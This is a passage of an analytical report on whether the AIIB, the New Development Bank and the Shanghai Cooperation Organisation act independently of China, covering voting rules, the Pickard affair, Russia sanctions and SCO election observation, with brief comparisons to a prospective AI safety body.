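Zou Jiayi succeeded Jin Liqun as AIIB president in January 2026. The governors had chosen her the previous June (The Week, *China's former Vice Finance Minister Zou Jiayi is AIIB's new President*, 2025). After leaving the finance ministry, she had been deputy secretary general of the national committee of China's top political advisory body, according to Ji in *Zou Jiayi on why multilateralism is an ‘infrastructure of global trust’*.

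Urgewald's *AIIB moves closer to Beijing's center of power* (2026) treats the appointment of Zou, a former vice minister, as a step towards Chinese control. That seems a little strong, since her predecessor, Jin, had also been a vice finance minister. But Jin had spent years at the Asian Development Bank, while Zou came to the post more directly from Chinese public life. Her background is a reason to watch the bank more closely, but not evidence that she takes instructions.

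The AIIB's president hires and dismisses staff, draws up the budget, recommends the vice-presidents and chairs the board of directors, which includes judging what the directors have agreed at meetings. The president's staff have already handled most of what the directors consider. A majority of the directors can reject a loan, but they cannot easily approve one that management has not prepared. In an ordinary year, this control over the agenda probably gives a president more influence over what the bank does than the veto gives China.

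China's veto matters most when it protects the president. Removing a president takes the same supermajority as electing one, so a president whom China supports could stay in office against the wishes of every other member. China cannot dismiss a president alone either. This formally protects President Zou from Beijing, though the protection may mean less to someone who has spent much of her career in Chinese government.

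The bank's accounts say that China has "significant influence" over the bank's policies through its votes on the board. In accounting, that term means the power to take part in an organisation's decisions without controlling them. The term fits the voting rules well, but the description is based only on votes and excludes any influence China gains from hosting the headquarters and holding the presidency.

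The charter calls for an open, merit-based selection of the president, and requires only that the person come from a member in the Asian region, which includes India, Australia and South Korea. A president may serve two five-year terms, so if the governors re-elect Zou, it may not become clear until 2036 whether the job is open to non-Chinese candidates in practice.

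## Has the AIIB acted independently of Beijing?

After ten years of lending, the AIIB does fairly well on two of the three tests of credibility. Other governments have joined and stayed, with Canada as a partial exception, and investors and other development banks rely on it. The third test, whether the bank acts against China's interest, is much harder to judge. Its loans do not go mainly to countries friendly with China, but in hardly any of its known decisions did the bank have to choose between China and the other members.

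### Where the money has gone

By September 2026 the bank had approved more than $79 billion for over 400 projects in 43 economies, according to Xinhua's *AIIB annual meeting eyes greater development impact, innovation* (2026). Its approved membership had nearly doubled since its founding, to 111, and it still had top credit ratings. In 2025 it borrowed $10.2 billion in 13 currencies, more than in any earlier year (AIIB, 2026).

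Even the World Bank relies on the AIIB to pay if some of its borrowers default. In 2023, according to Devex's *AIIB turns 10*, the AIIB agreed to guarantee some of the World Bank's loans to governments, which freed the World Bank to lend more. Zhu puts the guarantee at $1 billion.

India has borrowed the most from the AIIB. Between 2021 and 2025 the bank approved $6.2 billion for 34 Indian projects, or 16.8% of its total, according to Devex's *AIIB's 10th anniversary*. Turkey came second with $3.6 billion, and China third. Indian and Chinese soldiers had fought a deadly clash on their disputed border in 2020, so a bank that sided with Beijing in its disputes would probably not have lent India so much.

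But lending to India may also suit China. India is the bank's second-largest shareholder and has an enormous need for roads, railways and power lines, so an Asian infrastructure bank that neglected it would look like a Chinese fund. India's share of lending could also fall for purely financial reasons. In November 2022 the directors decided to limit how much of the bank's balance sheet could go to its largest borrower and to its largest three (AIIB, 2023). China benefits more directly from its own borrowing, though the benefit is small for an economy of its size.

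By the AIIB's own count, half of its financing up to mid-2023 went to projects it shared with other development banks. Zhu's figure for 2026 is over a third, but it covers only shared projects that another bank leads. Part of the AIIB's good record is therefore due to other banks' work. In one case, the World Bank was considering $300 million and the AIIB $200 million for Amaravati, a planned state capital in India. When the Indian government withdrew its request to the World Bank, the AIIB dropped out too. The projects the AIIB finances alone are a better guide to its independence.

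### Do China's friends get more projects?

Lending totals cannot show whether the AIIB favours countries close to China, because large countries borrow more whatever their politics. In *Not Two Worlds*, Huikuri and Shim (2026) tried to separate the effects of size and politics. Using yearly data up to 2025 on 62 AIIB members, excluding China and the rich countries, they tested which facts about a country in one year predicted whether it received a project in the next. Three of these facts measured closeness to China: trade with China, similar votes in the UN General Assembly, and membership of the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad.

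None of the three reliably predicted an AIIB project. World Bank lending and a seat on the World Bank's board both did. Five large shareholders have permanent directors on that board, and groups of countries share the other 20 seats, mostly by preset rules.

The table converts the estimates into probabilities for a country that would otherwise have a 30% chance of an AIIB project in a given year. The last column gives 95% confidence intervals.

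| Change in the country's position | Chance of a project | Range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | |
| Ten times as much World Bank lending | 34% | 32–36% |
| A seat on the World Bank's board | 56% | 36–74% |
| Membership of the Belt and Road Initiative | 42% | 25–60% |
| Founding membership of the AIIB | 68% | 50–83% |

The best guess is that membership in the Belt and Road Initiative raises a country's chance from 30% to 42%, but with only 350 observations, the true effect could be much larger or slightly negative. Huikuri and Shim conclude that the AIIB does not privilege China's allies, but it would be safer to say that they found no clear sign that it does. The advantage for founding members is larger and more certain. It could be a reward for joining early, but it could also reflect location, since most founders are in Asia, where the bank is supposed to concentrate under its charter.

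Huikuri and Shim tested whether the link between the two banks' lending is causal by using changes in the World Bank's cash reserves. These changes affect how much the World Bank lends to its regular clients but have no obvious connection with the AIIB's choices. By this method, raising a country's World Bank lending by a factor of 2.7 made an AIIB project 11% more likely, a stronger effect than a simple comparison shows.

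Huikuri and Shim believe the AIIB is poaching the World Bank's most important clients to extend China's influence. Besides the result for board seats, they point out that the AIIB tends to send these clients project leaders who have worked at Western international organisations. World Bank lending also predicted AIIB loans to governments but not to private companies, which would make sense if the aim were to win over governments.

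Joint financing is a simpler explanation for some of this. If the two banks often finance the same projects, countries that borrow from one will tend to borrow from the other. None of the tests excludes these shared projects. The comparison between governments and companies is also weak, because the two estimates are close enough that the difference could be due to chance. Joint financing is a weaker explanation for the board-seat result, because Huikuri and Shim controlled for how much each country borrowed from the World Bank.

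Earlier researchers got different results. Huikuri and Shim report that Kaya, Kilby and Kay (2021) studied the bank's first three years and found that countries without close economic ties to China were more likely to receive projects. Kaya and Woo (2022) looked at shares instead of loans and found that countries more politically distant from China tended to receive more generous allocations.

The AIIB had few projects in its first three years, so a handful of loans could have decided the result. Huikuri and Shim had nine years of data and also accounted for World Bank lending. A country may be a large World Bank client and have weak ties to China, so leaving out World Bank lending can make the weak ties appear to explain AIIB loans that actually followed the World Bank's. In one of Huikuri and Shim's alternative tests, which measured the amount of money, countries that voted less like China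 still received somewhat more, but the result was too weak to rely on.

Qian, Vreeland and Zhao (2023) found that the World Bank temporarily lent less to the AIIB's founding members after the AIIB opened. Huikuri and Shim describe this as a punishment for joining a rival. The founders may instead have asked the World Bank for less because they had a new lender. Either way, the finding is about the effects of joining the AIIB, and is little evidence of how the AIIB chooses its projects. It is also compatible with Huikuri and Shim's finding that AIIB loans did not predict later World Bank loans, because a country can join the AIIB without borrowing from it.

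The studies are good evidence that the bank doesn't simply favour China's allies, but they don't show whether Beijing influences it in other ways, because almost any pattern of lending fits some Chinese strategy. If the bank had lent mostly to China's allies, critics would have called that influence. When it lent to countries with weak ties to China, researchers thought it was trying to make up for those weak ties. When it lent to the World Bank's clients, they thought it was trying to take clients from the World Bank.

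### The Pickard affair

Bob Pickard, a Canadian public relations executive, ran the AIIB's communications for 15 months. He resigned on 12 June 2023 and left China two days later, saying he feared for his safety. The South China Morning Post reported his claim on social media that "Communist Party hacks" held key positions. He also said party members operated "like an invisible government inside the bank". The bank called the claims baseless, and China's foreign ministry denied them, according to Terra Daily (2023).

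The directors agreed to an internal inquiry on 15 June. The bank's general counsel, Alberto Ninio, a Brazilian, led a team of ten staff who had access to emails and messages and interviewed more than 30 people, including the president and the whole communications team. In its public report, AIIB said the team had found no evidence that the bank's decisions had been unduly influenced or that membership of a political party had interfered with anyone's duties. These findings leave open whether some staff belong to the Chinese Communist Party, but membership alone would prove little, since the party has about 100 million members.

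The inquiry had limits. The team had 12 days, which they acknowledged was too short to seek specific information from all staff, and they were investigating their own colleagues and superiors. The bank removed personal details from the public version. Pickard declined an interview and, according to the bank, never sent the written statement he had promised.

The team also noted that nobody had complained of political interference through the bank's grievance channels, but this is not very reassuring. The team itself concluded that those channels had failed to deal adequately with staff complaints about other matters, and a 2022 staff survey had already found that the bank needed to do more to encourage people to speak up.

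Pickard's case has problems too. The team found only one earlier record of him mentioning a colleague's party membership, in a private message in May 2023, and he withdrew the remark the following Monday. It also described long-running conflicts between him and his staff, which could have given him a grievance against the bank. This is the bank's version of events, which Pickard might have answered in his missing statement.

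Other insiders have given conflicting accounts. Danny Alexander, a former British minister who had been a vice-president since the bank's early days, told The Wire China that the allegations were "just nonsense". Daniel Wagner, a former senior investment officer at the bank, has warned of growing Chinese control, particularly since Zou became president, according to Adams and Solomon (2026), who oppose Canada's return. Alexander is hardly a neutral witness either, because he helped decide that Britain should join the bank and then helped run it.

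Huikuri and Shim traced the careers of 396 AIIB project leaders, mostly through their LinkedIn profiles. Indians led or helped to lead 21% of the projects, compared with 15% for Chinese nationals, and 88% of the leaders had worked for Western organisations, including private companies. A hidden Communist Party network could still exist above them, but it would have to work through many people who have no loyalty to the party and have careers to protect elsewhere.

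### Canada's unfinished review

Canada had joined the bank in 2018, committing nearly $1 billion for a stake of about 1%. On the day Pickard went public, the finance minister, Chrystia Freeland, halted all government activity at the bank and ordered a prompt review.

Six months later she widened the review. According to Department of Finance Canada's *Canada consulting with international partners to further review the Asian Infrastructure Investment* (2023), it would examine how the bank chooses projects, whether its environmental and social safeguards work, particularly against forced labour, and the bank's working culture and response to the allegations. Canadian officials had by then discussed the matter with Australia, Germany, Sweden and the United Kingdom. The Chinese scholar Gu, defending the bank in *Three lessons the AIIB learned after Pickard’s storm in a teacup*, asserts that Canada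 sought its allies' support in vain. Alexander said a year later that Britain was as committed to the bank as ever.

The review was still open in October 2026, according to China Money Network's *Canada Stalls on Rejoining China-Led Bank Amid Diplomatic Tensions* (2026). In November the current finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, met China's vice premier in Vancouver but announced no decision on the bank, according to the Globe and Mail's *Finance Minister hails Chinese bond issuance as evidence of warming relations* (2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney met Xi the following week. *Carney meets Zi Jinping* (2026), published by Meanwhile… back up North, reproduces the outcomes Carney's office announced, which covered pork, seafood, steel and student scholarships, but not the AIIB.

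By this point the decision was probably as much about trade and diplomacy as about Pickard's claims. Jeff Mahon, a former Canadian official who worked on China, suggested that Canada should get something in return for resuming its membership, because China would see the resumption as a win. Guy Saint-Jacques, a former ambassador to Beijing, thought the bank was well managed and wanted to know whether Canadian companies were getting enough out of it. Neither Canada's return nor a longer freeze would therefore show whether Pickard's claims are true. A published report on the questions Freeland set in 2023 would be far more informative.

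The freeze also leaves Canada with no part of its own in supervising a bank that still holds its money. The government said in 2023 that it would follow events through trusted partners who were still active shareholders.

### A complaints office without complaints

People who believe that an AIIB project has harmed them can complain to the bank's Project-affected People's Mechanism. It had registered no complaints by March 2026, according to Zhu. Campaigners take this as a sign that the mechanism does not work.

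The absence of complaints at the AIIB is weak evidence on its own. The African Development Bank's complaints office has registered only 1.1 complaints for every 100 projects (Goyal 2024, *External Review Report Recommends Sweeping Changes to the AIIB’s Independent Accountability Mechanism*). At that rate, the AIIB's 400 projects would have produced about four complaints, or about three excluding projects led by other banks. Having none is suspicious, but it could be due to chance.

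Goyal, who works for the advocacy group Accountability Counsel, has better evidence. People had filed 33 complaints about nine projects that the AIIB co-financed with other lenders, all with the other lenders' complaints offices. The AIIB's own office did not hear complaints about co-financed projects. For its other projects, people had to go through the borrower's complaints process and then the AIIB's management before complaining to the office. The International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's arm for lending to companies, has no such requirement. Its complaints office received 406 complaints in nearly 25 years and accepted 229.

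An outside expert commissioned by the AIIB recommended in 2024 that people be able to go straight to the complaints office. The expert also proposed that the bank either let the office hear complaints about jointly financed projects or be more open about how it deals with them. Most managers and some directors preferred minor changes because the office had not yet handled a case. That argument is circular if the rules kept cases away. The directors approved a revised policy in December 2025.

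The bank's record on disclosure looks better. AIIB received 515 requests for information in 2025 and declined two. But jobs and procurement were among the most common subjects, so the low refusal rate is weak evidence of how the bank treats requests for sensitive documents.

None of this points to Beijing in particular. Borrowing governments may prefer a weak complaints office, and so may managers who want to keep the bank small and fast. According to Devex, critics blame low standards on the bank's minimal structure. A weak complaints office matters to the question of independence mainly because outsiders lose a source of information. Complaints force a bank to explain publicly why it approved a project and who pressed for it.

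### What a clean record can hide

The directors have unanimously approved every project put to them, according to Huikuri and Shim. The bank's defenders can fairly reply that the real bargaining happens before the vote. Directors discussed the bank's energy strategy four times in 2022 before approving it, and the revision of the environmental and social framework took almost two years. But these were policies, on which every member expects to have a say, while managers choose the projects.

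A committee of five senior officials first decides whether a proposal should proceed. If they disagree or the proposal raises complex issues, a wider group of executives makes a recommendation and the president decides. Huikuri and Shim think political intervention is most likely at these early stages.

Two hypothetical banks each receive 100 proposals a year. At the first, the sponsor has no influence, and managers drop 20 proposals for technical reasons. Managers at the second also drop 20, but they drop five of those because they expect the sponsor to object. Both boards then approve the remaining 80 unanimously. The second bank's sponsor never had to give an instruction, so even an honest inquiry with access to every email might find no evidence of its influence.

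China may also have chosen not to interfere. Chris Legg, Australia's chief negotiator when governments set up the AIIB, made this case in Asia Times (2023). He was an unpaid adviser on the design of the bank's inquiry but did not see the evidence. In his view, China's main benefit from the bank is the chance to show that it can lead a respected institution, and secret interference would put that at risk.

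Legg's argument is persuasive, but it implies that the bank's independence should last only as long as China values the bank's reputation more than getting its way on any particular decision. A loan for a dam on land that both China and India claim would test that independence much more than a loan for a metro line in an Indian city. When the bank halted Russian lending in 2022, it acted against a partner of China, but not clearly against China itself.

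A proposal for such a dam would probably never reach the directors, because managers check early on whether a project raises questions of international relations. Every quarter the directors receive a list of the proposals that managers have accepted for further work. A list of the proposals they rejected, with the reasons, would be a better place to look for China's influence.

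## What do equal votes achieve at the New Development Bank, which has no Western members?

China has as many votes at the New Development Bank (NDB) as South Africa, whose economy is a small fraction of the size, and it cannot block anything alone. No Western government is a member. The NDB has less than a tenth as many members as the AIIB, and Western agencies give it lower credit ratings. If outsiders distrusted the AIIB mainly because of China's votes, we would expect them to trust the NDB more.

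### Equal shares, and a headquarters in Shanghai

The five founders, the BRICS countries, signed the bank's charter, the *Agreement on the New Development Bank*, in Fortaleza, Brazil, in July 2014. Under the charter, each founder took $10 billion of shares, paying in a fifth and promising the rest, the same split as at the AIIB. Each share carries one vote, and unlike the AIIB, the bank gives no extra votes to founders or small members.

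Press reports in 2014 said that India and Brazil had resisted China's attempts to hold a larger share of the bank, which China could easily have paid for. China accepted an equal share and got the headquarters, while India got the first presidency and South Africa the first regional office. The presidency rotates among the founders, but the headquarters stays in Shanghai. According to Fitch Ratings' credit report *New Development Bank* (2024), China also built the headquarters and is expected to provide the bank's strongest support.

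The charter limits a president to a single five-year term and reserves at least one vice-presidency for each founding country other than the president's. Dilma Rousseff, a former president of Brazil, took over in March 2023 for the rest of another Brazilian's term. Two years later the governors unanimously gave her five more years, which is hard to reconcile with the charter unless a part-term does not count. Russia, China and South Africa have never held the post. A Russian president would have made it harder for the bank to borrow while Western sanctions lasted, which may be one reason nobody objected to Rousseff's reappointment.

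### Two founders can block, three can lend

| Votes needed | Decisions |
|---|---|
| A majority of the votes cast | Loans, the budget, electing the president and most other matters |
| Two-thirds of all votes | Setting up special funds; making the board of directors resident |
| Two-thirds of all votes, including four of the five founders | Admitting or suspending members; raising capital; removing the president; amending the charter |

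At the end of 2025, each founder had 18.76% of the votes, according to the New Development Bank's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Bangladesh, the United Arab Emirates, Egypt and Algeria shared the other 6.2%. If one founder objects to a new member, the others can still admit the country because they have 81% of the votes and include four founders. If two founders object, the others include only three founders and have 62.5% of the votes, which is less than two-thirds. Any two founders can therefore block every decision in the lower two rows.

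Three founders can approve a loan because together they hold 56% of the votes. Two founders would fall short even with the support of all four newer members. China therefore needs one other founder to block a change to the charter, and two to get a loan approved against opposition. The other four founders could suspend China if it failed to meet its obligations, whereas the AIIB could not suspend China without its consent.

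New members can reduce the founders' share of the vote, but the founders must together keep at least 55%, so each could fall to 11% if they stayed equal. The founders' 500,000 shares would be 55% of a total of about 909,000, which is within the million that the charter already authorises. Newer members could therefore own about 409,000 shares, worth $41 billion, compared with the $3.3 billion they had at the end of 2025. Two founders would then have only 22% of the votes, but they could still block a new member because admission needs the support of four of the five founders.

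No newer member may have more than 7% of the votes, and members that do not borrow may not have more than 20% together. A country like Germany could hold a larger share than the 4% it has at the AIIB. But rich countries as a group could never block a decision by themselves, whereas the AIIB's Western members can block a supermajority if they all vote together.

The charter protects the founders' equal votes only indirectly. It doesn't cap a founder's shareholding or require members to buy shares when the bank raises capital. If China alone bought about $11.7 billion of new shares, it would have just over a third of the votes, enough for a veto. At least three of the other four founders would first have to agree to the increase, so China's votes stay equal to theirs only as long as two of the four continue to refuse.

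### A smaller bank with lower ratings

| | AIIB | NDB |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 111 approved | 10, and three more admitted but not yet in |
| Approved since opening | $70 billion for 365 projects (February 2026) | $43 billion for 139 projects (end of 2025) |
| Largest share of votes | China, 26.4% | Each founder, 18.8% |
| Borrowed in 2025 | $10.2 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Western credit ratings | AAA from all three major agencies | AA+ from S&P (2023), AA from Fitch (2024) |

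The NDB has lent a lot for its size. Its approvals come to about 80% of the capital its members have subscribed, compared with 70% at the AIIB. But almost all the money has gone to the founders, and the bank did not approve a project in any other member until 2024. At the end of 2023 the five largest borrowers accounted for 89% of its exposure, according to Fitch. The AIIB's figure a year earlier was 51%.

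Much of the difference in ratings comes from who the members are. S&P Global Ratings counts $10.2 billion that AAA-rated governments have promised the AIIB if it cannot pay its debts. When Fitch reviewed the NDB in 2024, the bank had no such promises from governments rated AA or better, so Fitch gave it no credit for its members' support. The Chinese agency CCXI's *2026 Credit Rating Report for New Development Bank* (2026) added two notches for the same support and rated the bank AAA. The Japanese analysts Masuda and Ito (2026) also rate it AAA. The lower Western ratings therefore partly reflect method, but many international investors look to them first.

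Borrowing costs are harder to compare. S&P found that the AIIB's bonds now pay about the same interest as the World Bank's, relative to the market. Masuda and Ito report that the NDB's funding costs have been falling, but they don't compare them with those of its peers.

The NDB has gone further in lending in its members' own currencies, which accounted for 46% of its approvals in 2025. If an Indian metro company collects fares in rupees and its loan is also in rupees, it does not owe more when the rupee falls. But most of this lending was in yuan, at 36% of all approvals, compared with 8% in rupees and 2% in South African rand. Dollars still account for about 60% of the portfolio.

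The charter requires audited accounts and transparent proceedings but lets the bank set its own rules on access to documents. The annual report breaks down approvals and payments by country, so readers can check how Russia's have changed.

### The halt in March 2022

On 3 March 2022, a week after Russia invaded Ukraine, both banks announced they were stopping business with Russia. AIIB's managers put all activities relating to Russia and Belarus "on hold and under review", saying they wanted to protect the bank's financial integrity. The New Development Bank stopped only new transactions, citing "uncertainties and restrictions", and began its statement with the "sound banking principles" in its charter (New Development Bank, 2022).

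The careful wording probably had a legal purpose. The NDB's charter forbids its staff to let a member's political character influence their decisions, so the bank could stop lending because it had become too risky, but not openly because Russia had invaded a neighbour.

The decision had little effect on the AIIB, which had only one Russian loan, but for the NDB it meant cutting off a founder that owned almost a fifth of the bank. None of the other four founders had imposed sanctions on Russia, and the NDB had no Western members whose directors could have pressed for the halt.

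### Why bond investors had so much influence

Members have paid about $10 billion into the NDB, and its outstanding loans total almost $22 billion. It borrows the difference. Its clients want a large share of their loans in dollars, so the bank can offer them good terms only if investors will lend it dollars cheaply for several years at a time.

Sanctions threatened the NDB's ability to borrow in dollars. The bank had sold its dollar bonds outside the United States, mainly in London, but Fitch feared that American banks might become reluctant to work with it. Investors who worry about sanctions can ask for more interest or refuse to buy. An extra quarter of a percentage point on a $1.25 billion bond costs only about $3 million a year, so the greater danger was that nobody would buy the bond.

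In July Fitch cut the NDB's rating from AA+ to AA, with a negative outlook, even though the bank had already stopped new Russian business. Russia was still a founder with a large stake. Fitch's main reason was the bank's dependence on cheap, long-term dollar bonds, according to BusinessLive's *Fitch downgrades Brics bank because of Russian links* (2022). S&P, however, kept its rating at AA+ the following February, according to New Development Bank (2023).

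The bank responded by trying to satisfy investors. In *BRICS-led bank plans US dollar bond to downplay Russia ties* (Gold, 2022), the bank's finance chief, Leslie Maasdorp, said it was planning a dollar bond whose terms would exclude Russia from the proceeds. The bank also promised investors that it complied fully with relevant international sanctions. It hoped to sell the bond by the end of 2022, but did so only in April 2023, after what Fitch called "a number of delays and obstacles". The bond raised $1.25 billion for green projects in Brazil, China, India and South Africa.

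Another possible explanation for the halt is that Beijing wanted it. A Bloomberg report in Caixin's *AIIB Halts Loans to Russia and Belarus Amid Sanctions* (2022) interpreted the AIIB's decision as a sign of China's caution about financing Russia. Both banks are headquartered in China, and they acted on the same day. China has only a fifth of the NDB's votes, so it could not have ordered that bank's halt, but it could have made its wishes known.

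The two explanations are compatible, since China also had reasons to keep both banks out of trouble with sanctions. But the bond market is the better-documented cause at the NDB. The halt came more than four months before the downgrade, which suggests that the bank acted because it expected trouble. The voting rules seem to have mattered very little. China has the same vote as Russia at the NDB and a veto at the other bank, yet the two banks reached almost the same decision on the same day. Both needed to sell dollar bonds, whereas a body that judged AI risks would not need to.

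### Russia since the halt

The NDB's accounts show no new approvals for Russia and no payments to it in 2025. Russian borrowers still owed about $2.1 billion at the end of the year, or 9.5% of outstanding loans, down from 11% two years earlier. The borrower of the AIIB's only Russian loan repaid it in full in 2025, so the AIIB no longer has money at risk there.

Russian borrowers have needed workarounds to repay the NDB. According to Fitch, they paid roubles to another international financial institution, which exchanged the money and credited the NDB with dollars. CCXI reports that a special decree by the Russian president allows borrowers to repay most of the loans on schedule. One loan, to a multilateral bank with close links to Russia, went bad because sanctions prevented the borrower from paying in dollars or other major currencies.

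Russia remains as much a part of the bank politically as ever. Its finance minister became chair of the governors in July 2025, and the bank held its 2026 annual meeting in Moscow. Sputnik Brasil, a Russian state outlet, reported in *Participação da Rússia no Banco do BRICS é crucial para o fortalecimento* (2026) that Rousseff told President Vladimir Putin in September that Russia's presence in the bank was essential. Russia and two other founders could approve a Russian loan if managers put one forward. They have not done so for over four years, which suggests that the others value access to dollars more than solidarity with Russia.

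However, the pressure from dollar investors may weaken. The bank borrowed 25 billion yuan on China's domestic bond market in 2025, and it now owes roughly as much on yuan bonds as on dollar bonds. At the Moscow meeting, Russia's prime minister called for more lending in national currencies (New Development Bank, 2026). A loan in yuan or roubles would avoid some of the difficulties of a dollar loan, but dollar investors could still object to it. They still matter because the bank borrowed another $2 billion from them in February 2026.

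Yuan borrowing also gives China influence beyond its equal vote. Under the charter, the bank needs a member's permission to sell bonds in that member's territory or currency, and to exchange the proceeds for other currencies. When dollars were scarce, China's central bank let the NDB raise up to 40 billion yuan and swap it into dollars. This helped the bank greatly, but China could refuse permission next time without asking the other founders. India has the same power over rupee bonds, but the NDB has not issued any yet.

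### Did equality buy trust or slow the bank down?

Equal votes seem to have helped the founders trust one another. India agreed to put the bank in Shanghai, and at the end of 2024 it had a larger share of the approved projects than China. Both countries stayed in the bank after their 2020 border clash. But India is also the largest borrower from the AIIB, where China has a veto. So while India may have insisted on equal votes as a condition of helping to found the NDB, it doesn't need them to borrow from a Chinese-led bank.

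Members other than the five founders have gained much less from equal voting. At the Moscow meeting, Russia's deputy prime minister, Alexey Overchuk, praised the way members make decisions regardless of the size of their economies (SUFE's *New Development Bank 11th Annual Meeting in Moscow Charted Course* (2026)). That is true of China and South Africa, which have equal votes, but Bangladesh, with far more people than South Africa, has less than a tenth of its votes and shares a director with three other countries.

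The equal votes probably have not slowed lending. By the end of 2020 the bank had approved $24.4 billion, according to Gold, and it approved only about $19 billion more in the next five years. Emergency pandemic loans inflated some of these figures, but the voting rules were the same throughout, so they cannot explain the fall. A more likely cause is that the bank lost Russia as a borrower and lost easy access to dollars. The bank set out to approve $30 billion between 2022 and 2026. To reach that target, it would need to approve at least $11 billion in 2026, more than three times its 2025 total.

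The rules may have slowed the admission of new members, since any two founders can keep a country out. The bank admitted nobody for its first six years, while the AIIB, which needs only an ordinary majority, admitted dozens. But applicants also caused some of the delay. Uruguay, for example, was completing the formalities in 2024 and had not finished by the end of 2025.

Iran is a harder case for the founders. Its central bank said in August 2026 that it would soon join, but Fernández reported in *Iran Says It Will Join the BRICS Bank* (2026) that the NDB could not confirm this. Iran already belongs to BRICS, whose leaders asked the bank in 2025 to consider members' applications quickly. But it is under heavy American sanctions, so admitting it could frighten the same investors who were frightened over Russia.

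## What does the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation show about consensus and about judging member states?

The New Development Bank's founders can outvote one another on a loan, but at the SCO any of the ten members, however small, can veto almost any decision. Unlike either bank, the SCO also sends observers to its members' elections and announces whether they were democratic. Judging members in this way is much closer than lending to what an AI safety body would do. The veto has protected India against China and Pakistan, but the election verdicts are so uniformly favourable that outsiders learn very little from them.

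### One objection is enough

The *Charter of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*, which China, Russia and four Central Asian states signed in June 2002, requires the SCO's bodies to decide by consensus, or "by agreement without vote". The only exception is a decision to suspend or expel a member, in which the state concerned has no say. All the other members must still agree, so an objection from any one of them is enough to keep in a state that breaks the rules. China can block its own suspension from the AIIB without help, but at the SCO it would need another member, such as Russia or Pakistan, to object.

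The charter lets a member record its disagreement without blocking a decision, and stay out of a joint project while the others go ahead. But it has no fallback vote of the kind WAICO's agreement allows. Members settle disputes about the charter by consultation, without a court, and carry out decisions under their own national laws.

The heads of state meet once a year and set the SCO's direction. Prime ministers approve the budget, and foreign ministers and national coordinators prepare the summits. The permanent staff work at the secretariat in Beijing and at the Regional Anti-Terrorist Structure in Tashkent, which coordinates efforts against terrorism, separatism and extremism and helps organise joint exercises. The post of secretary-general rotates among the members every three years, so China cannot keep it as it has kept the AIIB's presidency. The charter forbids secretariat officials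 from taking instructions from governments, although the secretariat recruits them by national quota.

Changing any of this also takes agreement. At their Bishkek summit in September 2026, SCO leaders signed a protocol amending the charter, according to The Hitavada's *SCO leaders sign Bishkek Declaration marking regional alliance’s 25th anniversary summit* (2026). Such protocols take effect only after ratification.

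Enlargement has made agreement harder. India and Pakistan joined the six founders in 2017, Iran in 2023 and Belarus in 2024. If each member independently had a 5% chance of objecting to a given text, six members would agree on 74% of texts and ten members on 60%. In practice, the effect depends more on which states join than on how many. India and Pakistan, for example, are likely to object to each other's wording on terrorism, which is one of the SCO's main subjects.

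The charter opens membership only to states in the region, so the United States could at most become an observer. According to a widely repeated but poorly documented account, it asked for that status in 2005 and the SCO refused. Under SCO rules, observers can attend foreign ministers' public meetings and speak with the chair's consent, but they cannot vote. If the account is right, Washington therefore lost access to some meetings and documents but no power over decisions. The refusal would still have mattered as a signal, because an organisation that says it is not directed against anyone would have turned down a government that asked to observe.

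### India stops a statement

The SCO's defence ministers met in Qingdao, China, in June 2025, about a month after a military clash between India and Pakistan. On 22 April, an attack at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir, had killed 26 people, and India blamed Pakistan. The draft statement left out Pahalgam but mentioned Balochistan, a Pakistani province where separatists had hijacked a train in March, according to The Mirror Asia's *India refuses to sign SCO over Pahalgam* (2025).

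India's defence minister, Rajnath Singh, refused to sign. Deccan Chronicle's *Rajnath Skips SCO Note Over Terror Silence* reports that Indian officials said their concerns about terrorism were "not acceptable to one particular country". Singh could have let the text pass and put India's opinion on record, but then the SCO would have condemned violence in Pakistan and ignored violence against Indians. The meeting ended without a joint statement. China, the host and a close partner of Pakistan, could not override the objection.

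India got its wording two months later. The declaration from the Tianjin summit, which ended on 1 September, condemned the Pahalgam attack (*A Tale of Two Summits*, China-US Focus, 2025). Prime Minister Narendra Modi attended, on his first trip to China in seven years. Beijing presumably wanted a successful summit, and a second Indian refusal would have spoiled it. The veto therefore gave India some bargaining power as well as the ability to block a statement.

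One member stopped the SCO from issuing a statement, which shows a limited kind of independence from the sponsor. Blocking a statement is easier than getting the SCO to adopt something China opposes. The statement was also not binding, so blocking it did little harm. A veto would do more harm if it blocked an urgent warning.

The members have found wording that lets them sign joint statements despite their disagreements. The Bishkek Declaration, published in Chinese by Xinhua as *上海合作组织二十五周年比什凯克宣言* (2026), lists by name the eight members that support China's Belt and Road Initiative. The list includes every member except India and the initiative's proposer, China. Another passage condemns the military strikes on Iran and offers condolences for the death of its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, without naming the attackers. Vaguer text is easier for ten governments to sign, but readers learn less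 from it about what those governments think.

Financial cooperation has also been slow. The declaration records progress by the "relevant" members towards an SCO development bank, which suggests that not all ten are taking part, and calls for further work on it. The SCO's existing association of banks had still not admitted an Iranian bank three years after Iran joined the SCO. Such projects can go ahead without reluctant members, but the states that want a bank still have to agree on one.

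### Two verdicts on the same election

The SCO's foreign ministers approved rules for election missions in 2006. The mission to Kazakhstan's parliamentary election in August 2026 lasted five days. It was the SCO's 77th mission and its 16th in that country, according to IPD, a Pakistani organisation.

On the eve of the vote, the head of the mission, Deputy Secretary-General T. R. Midhun, briefed the observers in Astana. SCO (2026) reports that he promised impartial, independent and objective monitoring, and told the observers to respect Kazakh law and the principle of non-interference in Kazakhstan's internal affairs. Objective monitoring is hard to reconcile with non-interference, because a finding that officials had miscounted the votes would be a comment on internal affairs. According to SCO (2026), the observers watched polling stations open and close on election day, talked to officials,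 other observers and voters, and then met to discuss a draft of their final statement.

The next day the mission called the election transparent and democratic, as Kazakhstanskaya Pravda's *Миссия ШОС признала прошедшие выборы прозрачными и демократичными* (2026) reported. RAPSI's *Миссии СНГ и ШОС высоко оценили организацию выборов в Казахстане* (2026) reported that the heads of that mission and of the one from the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a grouping of former Soviet republics, praised the organisation of the vote and said that it fully complied with Kazakh law.

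A third group of observers disagreed. They were on a mission led by the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), to which Kazakhstan also belongs. The *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026), from the OSCE's election office, ODIHR, found that the election lacked political pluralism because every party on the ballot supported the president's policies and independents could not stand. Observers saw far fewer people voting than the official turnout implied, and they negatively assessed more than a third of the counts they watched.

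| Election | SCO observers | OSCE-led observers |
|---|---|---|
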